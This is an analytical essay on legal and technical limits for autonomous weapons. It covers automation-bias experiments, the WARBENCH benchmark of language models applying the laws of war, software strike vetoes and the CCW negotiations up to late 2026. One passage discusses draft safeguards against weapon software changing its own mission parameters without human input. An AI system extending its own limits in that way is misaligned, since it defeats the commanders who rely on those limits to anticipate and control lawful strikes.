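Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people often deferred to a robot when it disagreed with them. In their first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. In each round they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, labelled as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its label, and they had to remember whether it had shown an enemy or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they then decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time and their decision on whether to kill 61.9 per cent of the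 time. Their initial identifications were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but in rounds where the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 53.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

Military training may help people resist wrong advice from an AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within 7 or 10 seconds. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials analysed, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice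 as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, which would also be a serious problem. But this figure seems to count every trial in which cadets kept their original answer after receiving correct advice, including those where that answer was already right. It therefore probably overstates how much the cadets distrusted the AI.

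Holbrook's participants had only a memory of a briefly shown image, so they had nothing to check the robot's answer against. In the trials that Kahn and colleagues used to measure automation bias, the identifying features were visible enough for people to check the answer themselves. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the two experiments' results. If so, a supervisor with sharp live video is much more useful than one who sees a blurred image labelled "tank".

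Research outside the military supports the same conclusion. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for bias was much weaker where experts worked on tasks like those in their own jobs. In an experiment with AI-assisted pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make its effects more severe.

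*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, reports that no participant advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and several questioned its grasp of morality. This is weak evidence that the advice did not sway them, because people may not notice how much advice has influenced them.

Participants in these experiments always had to give an answer, whereas the main task of an autonomous weapon's supervisor is to interrupt an attack that will otherwise go ahead. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for failures to act when a system gives no prompt. A munition that has misclassified an ambulance as a troop carrier gives none, so the supervisor has to spot the mistake unaided, perhaps after 25 uneventful minutes.

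### Does an unrecallable weapon excuse its user?

The treaty's wording on cancelling an attack makes no exception for cases where cancelling is not feasible. The ICRC's version of the customary rule does, because it requires attackers only to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. Under that version, someone who launched a munition without a radio could truthfully say that stopping it was impossible.

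The ICRC answers that the law may then have required a different weapon, one that a person could have stopped. It in effect judges feasibility both when the commander chooses the weapon and just before the strike. This is persuasive because Article 57 separately requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. If feasibility were judged only just before the strike, commanders could reduce their duties by choosing weapons they could not control.

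What a commander has to do depends on the alternatives. If a truck carries two munitions that are identical except that one has a radio, the commander should normally use the one with the radio. If jamming has cut every radio link in the area, the radio makes no difference. If the only alternative is an artillery barrage, the autonomous munition may be safer for civilians even though nobody can recall it. Under the existing rules, a commander with no acceptable weapon has to wait or give up the attack.

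The ICRC's answer works less well for an army that has bought only munitions it cannot recall, because its commanders have no better weapon to choose. Quéguiner says the law doesn't oblige states to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, and if so, it is hard to see why it would oblige them to own sophisticated radios. The ICRC's proposed treaty would partly close this gap by requiring that the weapon itself allow supervision, or at least be able to self-destruct.

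### The ethical governor

The best-known proposal for building legal checks into the weapon came from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he described an "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The ethical governor sits between the part of the software that proposes an attack and the part that fires, and can veto the attack.

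Arkin wrote the laws of war and the rules of engagement as a list of prohibitions, such as a ban on firing at a cemetery, and a list of obligations, such as an order to attack a particular kind of target. The governor permits fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. It then searches for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to civilians, and withholds fire if none is acceptable.

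In one simulation, modelled on an incident in Afghanistan, the governor held fire on Taliban fighters because they had gathered in a cemetery. Its reasoning was sound given the facts, but the simulation supplied those facts. A real weapon would have to establish that the people were fighters and the place was a cemetery. If its sensors misidentified a funeral as a military gathering, the governor would apply its rules to false information.

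### Applying the rules to a written scene

Language models have since made the first half of the problem, applying the rules, look much easier. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 written scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. They included dilemmas such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. Three language models graded the answers using checklists written by military lawyers. A model's compliance score is the share of legal constraints that its recommendations satisfied.

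| Models | Where they ran | Compliance score | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading commercial models | Remote servers | 85.0–92.0% | Not part of the timing test |
| Three large open models | Remote servers | 75.6–82.2% | Not part of the timing test |
| Three small models | A gaming laptop | 31.0–38.5% | 27–31 seconds |
| The same three, compressed to 4-bit precision | A gaming laptop | 7.5–14.5% | 17–20 seconds |

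If three legal constraints applied to a strike and the best model had a 92 per cent chance of respecting each, independently of the others, it would respect all three only 78 per cent of the time. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations and attacks on protected sites another 27 per cent. Most violations occurred because a model failed to recognise that a constraint applied.

The models that did well ran on remote servers, and a munition that had to consult one by radio would be as vulnerable to jamming as a munition with a human supervisor. Compressed models are easier to carry on board, but those tested gave mostly unlawful recommendations and still met the five-second limit in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios. They were general-purpose, however, and a small model trained for one narrow legal task might do much better.

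The grading is also open to question, since the three judging models were among the nine under test. The tests date from January and February 2026, so the best scores are weak evidence of what later models can do.

A higher WARBENCH score would not show that a munition could identify a hospital from its sensor data, which is the harder half of the problem. WARBENCH presents the facts in words, so a model that reads "a hospital stands next to the depot" only has to apply the rule that hospitals are protected.

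### Recognising people and their status

Search and rescue is one source of data for software that detects people from the air. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), most datasets in one of the categories it surveys are for search and rescue, and a series of contests running to 2025 tested how well software could find swimmers at sea. This work is useful for counting bystanders, since rescue drones and weapons both need to detect people. But a rescuer doesn't need to know whether a person is a civilian, so rescue data do little to help software learn to identify civilians.

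People also look very small from the air. The reconnaissance drone in the earlier example films a strip 500 metres wide. If its video is 1,920 pixels across, each pixel covers 26 centimetres of ground. A soldier lying flat is then six or seven pixels long, a white cloth a metre wide is about four pixels across, and a raised arm is narrower than one pixel. At that height the drone might detect a person, but it could hardly determine whether the person was wounded or surrendering. A munition would get more detailed images as it approached, but would have less time to use them.

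Recognition is also harder in the dark, and a detector trained only on daylight images may miss people at night whom it would find by day. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* that an existing set of drone images for detecting military objects lacks thermal and night-time scenes.

### Withholding fire and authorising it

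Imperfect recognition can still protect people if it is used only to stop strikes. Suppose a munition has an extra camera and software that holds fire if it detects red crosses, raised hands or people near the target. Every strike must still pass the original tests, so this check can only reduce the set of possible strikes. If all the strikes in the original set were lawful, those that remain are lawful too.

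Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of every 100 vehicles matching the target profile are ones the munition must not attack. If the software veto blocks 8 of those 10 and wrongly blocks 9 of the other 90, the munition can still attack 83 vehicles, 2 of them unlawful targets. The veto misses one in five protected vehicles, but it still greatly reduces the unlawful share, from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

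But the veto helps only with problems the software's sensors can detect. If the crews of the 10 protected vehicles have surrendered by radio, the sensors will not detect it. The software would block strikes on about one in ten of these vehicles by accident, the same rate as for the others, so the unlawful share would stay at 10 per cent. When the software does not block a strike, that is useful evidence that nobody is standing on the tank with raised hands, but it is no evidence about a surrender by radio. To authorise a strike, the software would have to rule out every reason the strike might be unlawful, including reasons with no visible sign.

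A veto also has drawbacks. If the software mistakes a tank that is a lawful target for a protected object, the munition holds fire and keeps searching, and it could then attack an ambulance that the software fails to recognise. Enemy troops could also trigger the veto by painting red crosses on their tanks, although the law forbids this. If an interceptor held fire because it detected people nearby, the rocket it should have stopped might kill many more people than the interception would have.

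The largest drawback may be that commanders who trust the veto launch munitions over busier roads, which could cancel out its benefit. In the example, the veto cuts unlawful strikes to about a fifth, so a commander who relied on it to send munitions where protected vehicles were five times as common would cause about as many unlawful strikes as before. It is safer to choose the limits as if the veto did not exist and count any strikes it prevents as extra protection. By the ICRC's reasoning about the choice of weapons, a commander with two otherwise equal munitions might also be obliged to use the one with the veto.

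### Can code do what the law requires?

The ICRC says that judgements about people's status are contextual and qualitative, and that nobody can reduce them to formulas or numbers to code into a target profile. This argument is strong against the weapons in service, which compare sensor readings with a stored pattern, but weaker against newer software. A language model might recognise a surrender from a written description of an unusual gesture, even though nobody programmed it with a formula for surrender.

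Software of that kind raises a different problem under the ICRC's proposals, which would ban unpredictable weapons. A heat threshold is easy to predict but insensitive to context. A large neural network can use much more context, but its user may be unable to predict when it will fail. Defina notes that such systems can make mistakes no human would, such as classifying an object as something completely different.

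Some legal judgements are also hard to score even after the event. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counts how often language models choose to strike purely civilian targets, and treats any such strike as apparently illegal. It also counts strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses, but a high count of these does not mean that a model broke the law, because the legality of each strike depends on proportionality and precautions. Engineers who want to train software on such cases would first need lawyers to agree on the right answers.

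Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the weapons should be compared with human soldiers, who also make mistakes. In support, Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. A machine can be put at more risk to confirm a target, since nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. It also feels no fear or desire for revenge. The crew of the USS Vincennes, by contrast, shot down an airliner partly because they misread correct information under stress.

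The reply is right that perfection is the wrong standard. But it needs evidence that software makes fewer mistakes than people when both face the same combat scenes, and none of the experiments described here measures that. Holbrook's participants were right 72 per cent of the time at an artificial memory game, while the best model in WARBENCH scored 92 per cent on written scenarios. These were different tasks, and neither tested performance in combat, so the scores don't show whether people or software would do better there.

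Averages can also hide how mistakes are distributed. If each of 100 gunners has a 2 per cent chance of misjudging a scene, about two will get it wrong. If 100 munitions share software that misreads one type of ambulance, all of them may attack ambulances of that type until someone notices. An army can then correct all the munitions with one update, which it cannot do with gunners, but only if it checks what the munitions hit.

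Even if software did outperform soldiers, this would answer only the ICRC's argument about accuracy. The ICRC also reads the law as giving the decision to people, who remain accountable for it, and a lower error rate doesn't change who the law makes responsible.

Comparing the gunner with the software also leaves out a third option, a gunner who uses the software. A gunner with a detector that highlights people near the tank can benefit from its sharper sensors and still know that the enemy battalion surrendered ten minutes ago. Where the link works and there is time, an army that wants fewer mistakes has good reason to prefer this combination to either the gunner or the software alone. Where the link has failed, the choice may be between a munition whose software can veto the strike and one without that veto, and the veto is usually worth having. When judging the launch, the commander must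 still assume that the software will miss some of the people it is meant to protect.

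## What have states accepted about such limits?

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years. They have agreed that limits on targets, time and area are useful, but they have not agreed that any state is obliged to set them.

Most of this work took place in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group adopts its reports by consensus, so one state can block a clause that all the others want. In 2023 the parties to the convention asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group therefore drafted the contents of a document without knowing whether it would be a treaty, a political declaration or something weaker. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the group had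 met for 30 days over three years, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### The draft of December 2025

Limits were not new to the group. Its 2023 report already said that states should limit the types of target, the duration and the scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), made them part of a broader requirement, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should ensure this through several measures, including:

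- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and has due regard for ethics
- limits on the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements
- safeguards so that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
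- a "defined perimeter" and a restriction to "military objects", to make harm to civilians less likely.

In this draft, targets, time and area are limited so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects. Legal assessment by a human is a separate item on the list, so the limits do not replace human judgement. The user of the loitering munition has set every kind of limit the draft mentions (one strike, on an armoured vehicle, in 20 square kilometres, within half an hour), but would still have to assess whether the attack was lawful.

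However, the draft only recommends these measures, using the word "should", and it sets no maximum area, duration or number of strikes. The phrase "military objects" is also ambiguous. The ICRC reads it as a restriction to military objectives by nature, but a lawyer could argue that it covers a truck the army requisitioned that morning.

A firmer clause prohibits using autonomous weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. The clause applies existing law and leaves each state to decide how much it must limit those effects.

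### What changed before the group adopted its report

By July 2026 the measures had moved to paragraph 36 of a draft final report. Panama called the paragraphs on human judgement and control the heart of the discussion, according to a United Nations transcript. Bonnie Docherty, the campaigners' representative, described what remained of paragraph 36 in a statement on 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). It still included the chain of command; the restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements; the rule that only a human can change the mission parameters; and the ability to deactivate the weapon. It no longer included the restriction to military objects.

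In its August comments, the ICRC called the draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and urged states to keep the detail in paragraph 36. It also asked them to restore the limit on targets by adding that "the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature", and to ban weapons that the presence, proximity or contact of a person can trigger. It feared that without such additions the text would do little more than restate IHL. In arguing for the ban, it also warned of a danger outside war, since police forces might acquire weapons designed to target people, and human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

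Most of the late changes took the text in the other direction. On 3 September the chair circulated a revision that dropped an earlier paragraph against states manufacturing or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that he deleted it because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

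The group adopted its report on the evening of 4 September. The following week Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and some practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text also lost material on predictability, design and development, and international law beyond IHL.

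France listed limits on a system changing its own mission parameters among the missing items. That clause seems to have been dropped in the final hours, because Turkey was still commenting on it on the last day. This matters because every geofence and timer depends on the settings staying as the user left them. If a munition's software could extend its search from 30 minutes to 60, the user would have assessed the wrong set of strikes. The prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit might cover the worst cases, but a specific rule would have been easier to apply.

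The limits on targets, time and area may have been better preserved. France did not list them among the missing elements, and the chair said that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgement and sets out "relevant measures". Italy welcomed measures that put these two concepts into practice. But none of these speakers named the limits, and Panama's complaint might cover some of them, so the statements are weak evidence that every limit was kept in full.

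The placement of the word "human" may also prove important. Docherty had asked states to attach it to both "judgment" and "control". After the adoption, the chair and the United States both spoke of "control and human judgment", which attaches it only to judgment. A state could use that wording to argue that software enforcing a geofence supplies the control, though it would be harder to argue that the software also supplies the judgment.

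### Choosing a class is not choosing a target

The group's adopted report also describes the weapons under discussion. Paragraph 25 covers weapons and technological components that work together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with deadly results, without an operator intervening. Sari quotes the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) and calls it a mixed success.

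Someone might object that a munition limited to armoured vehicles is not really autonomous, because its user has already chosen what it will attack. Before the adoption, the chair recorded an understanding that rules this out. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, he distinguished two situations:

- The people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified.
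- They have set a category or class, and the system determines which objects within it to identify, select and engage.

The loitering munition still fits the description of an autonomous weapon, however narrow the class of targets set for it. This supports the ICRC's view that the user of such a weapon has not chosen a target in the ordinary sense. It also limits how far states can rely on Sari's earlier argument that picking a class is already part of target selection.

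The distinction will be hard to apply to some attacks. Suppose a user watches ten tanks drive into a valley and launches a munition at them. By the chair's example, the user has determined a specific group. But if the munition searches the valley for anything that looks like a tank, it can also hit an eleventh vehicle that the user never saw, just as it could if the user had named only a class. The chair also said that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Whether the munition can tell the ten tanks from other vehicles may therefore matter, but his remarks do not settle the point.

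Delegations had also argued about timing. According to another United Nations transcript, one objected to wording that would have referred to the moment of engagement, arguing that the essential question was who determines the target, not precisely when the weapon carries out that decision. This is convincing for a cruise missile aimed at a building, but less so if several hours pass and the target can move or change its status.

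Sari is mainly concerned that the word "capable" is too broad. In a network, one sensor might detect a vehicle, a separate program might confirm that it is a target, and whichever weapon is nearest might strike it. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so people may not be able to say beforehand which components make up the autonomous weapon. This would also complicate limits, because a geofence stored in one drone does not restrict another drone that receives the same target data unless someone sets the limits for the whole network.

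### A text that creates no new duties

Turkey joined the consensus on conditions that show how little the report binds anyone. It stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey reads "must" in the text as reflecting duties that a state already has. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it said that accepting the wording did not mean accepting it as customary law. It also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

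Much of this follows from the group's mandate, because a set of elements for an undecided instrument cannot by itself create obligations. The ICRC does not claim that existing law demands direct control at every stage either. The disagreement is over whether existing law is enough. In Turkey's view, a state that sets no time limit breaks no rule as long as its attacks comply with the general law. The ICRC wants failure to set a time limit to be a violation in itself, so that others can object before an unlawful strike happens.

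The United States made a similar point to Turkey's about legal accuracy, though in friendlier terms. On 3 September it said its main remaining concern was to state legal principles correctly and to mark clearly anything that was not a legal principle. A limit on duration would need to be marked in this way, because no treaty sets a maximum duration for an autonomous attack.

### Directive 3000.09

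The Pentagon imposes time and area limits on its own weapons through Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The version of 25 January 2023, which Sari cites in his 2026 paper, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a "timeframe and geographic area" consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

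The directive sets no maximum for either limit, so a weapon that searches inhabited farmland for two hours meets the requirement if the commander intends that search. A separate provision protects the farmers by requiring the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive also requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like the UN draft, it treats the limits and human judgement as separate requirements.

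The Pentagon's directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use in the field. It exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by striking objects, and limits work best for such weapons. Because the directive is policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without consulting Congress or other states. Tan's defence of its definitions in 2026 shows that their wording is in dispute.

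### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, a periodic meeting that can start negotiations on a new protocol. The group had recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC urged states to launch negotiations there, arguing that autonomous weapons were already in use and spreading fast.

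Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies in full, that these weapons can reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide what form human control takes. On that view, a state may choose to use a geofence or a time limit, but other states may not require it to.

The United States has also opposed a binding treaty, arguing that existing law suffices, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint in March 2026. But it was more interested than Russia in working out the details. In September it proposed several more years of talks, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical issues. These would clarify how IHL applies and "what specific measures states should implement" to support compliance. Those measures could well include limits on time and area, as recommended practice.

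Supporters of a treaty replied that more discussion would not resolve the remaining differences. Austria wanted to negotiate on the basis of the agreed elements, and Panama suggested that five days of meetings would be enough if the group was only going to repeat itself. Switzerland preferred a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. Human Rights Watch thought the September text was a sufficient foundation despite its gaps. Docherty had already said that the ban on targeting people could wait for the negotiations.

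The conference gave the group a two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument whose legal force remains undecided, rather than a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Although 98 states were on record as supporting binding rules, that was not enough under the consensus rule. The result is closer to what the United States had described in September than to what Austria wanted, but it does oblige the group to work towards a document.

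The legal force of that document will depend on its wording as well as its title. If states adopted the December 2025 draft unchanged as a treaty, it would bind them to a text that says they "should" limit duration and area. A political declaration with numerical limits might influence commanders more, even though no court could enforce it.

### The precedent of the mine rules

The 1996 mine rules, which states also negotiated under the CCW, show how specific binding limits can be. An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand must either put them in a marked area that troops monitor, with a fence or other barrier that effectively keeps civilians out, or use mines that destroy themselves. No more than one in ten of these self-destructing mines may fail to do so within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

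These limits are much stricter than anything in the group's drafts. The rule on area requires a physical barrier watched by soldiers, whereas a "defined perimeter" could be just a boundary set in a weapon's software. The rule on time sets a numerical limit and a permitted failure rate, so an inspector could test whether a mine complies.

Even so, most states went on to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 through a separate treaty outside the CCW, where no single state could block it. The 98 supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons could try the same route. India, South Korea and South Africa warned against this in September because it might produce competing sets of rules.

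The mine ban treaty led many armies to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia, China and India never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave. Similarly, a separate treaty on autonomous weapons could impose the ICRC's limits on every state that joined, but the states building the most advanced of these weapons would probably not join.
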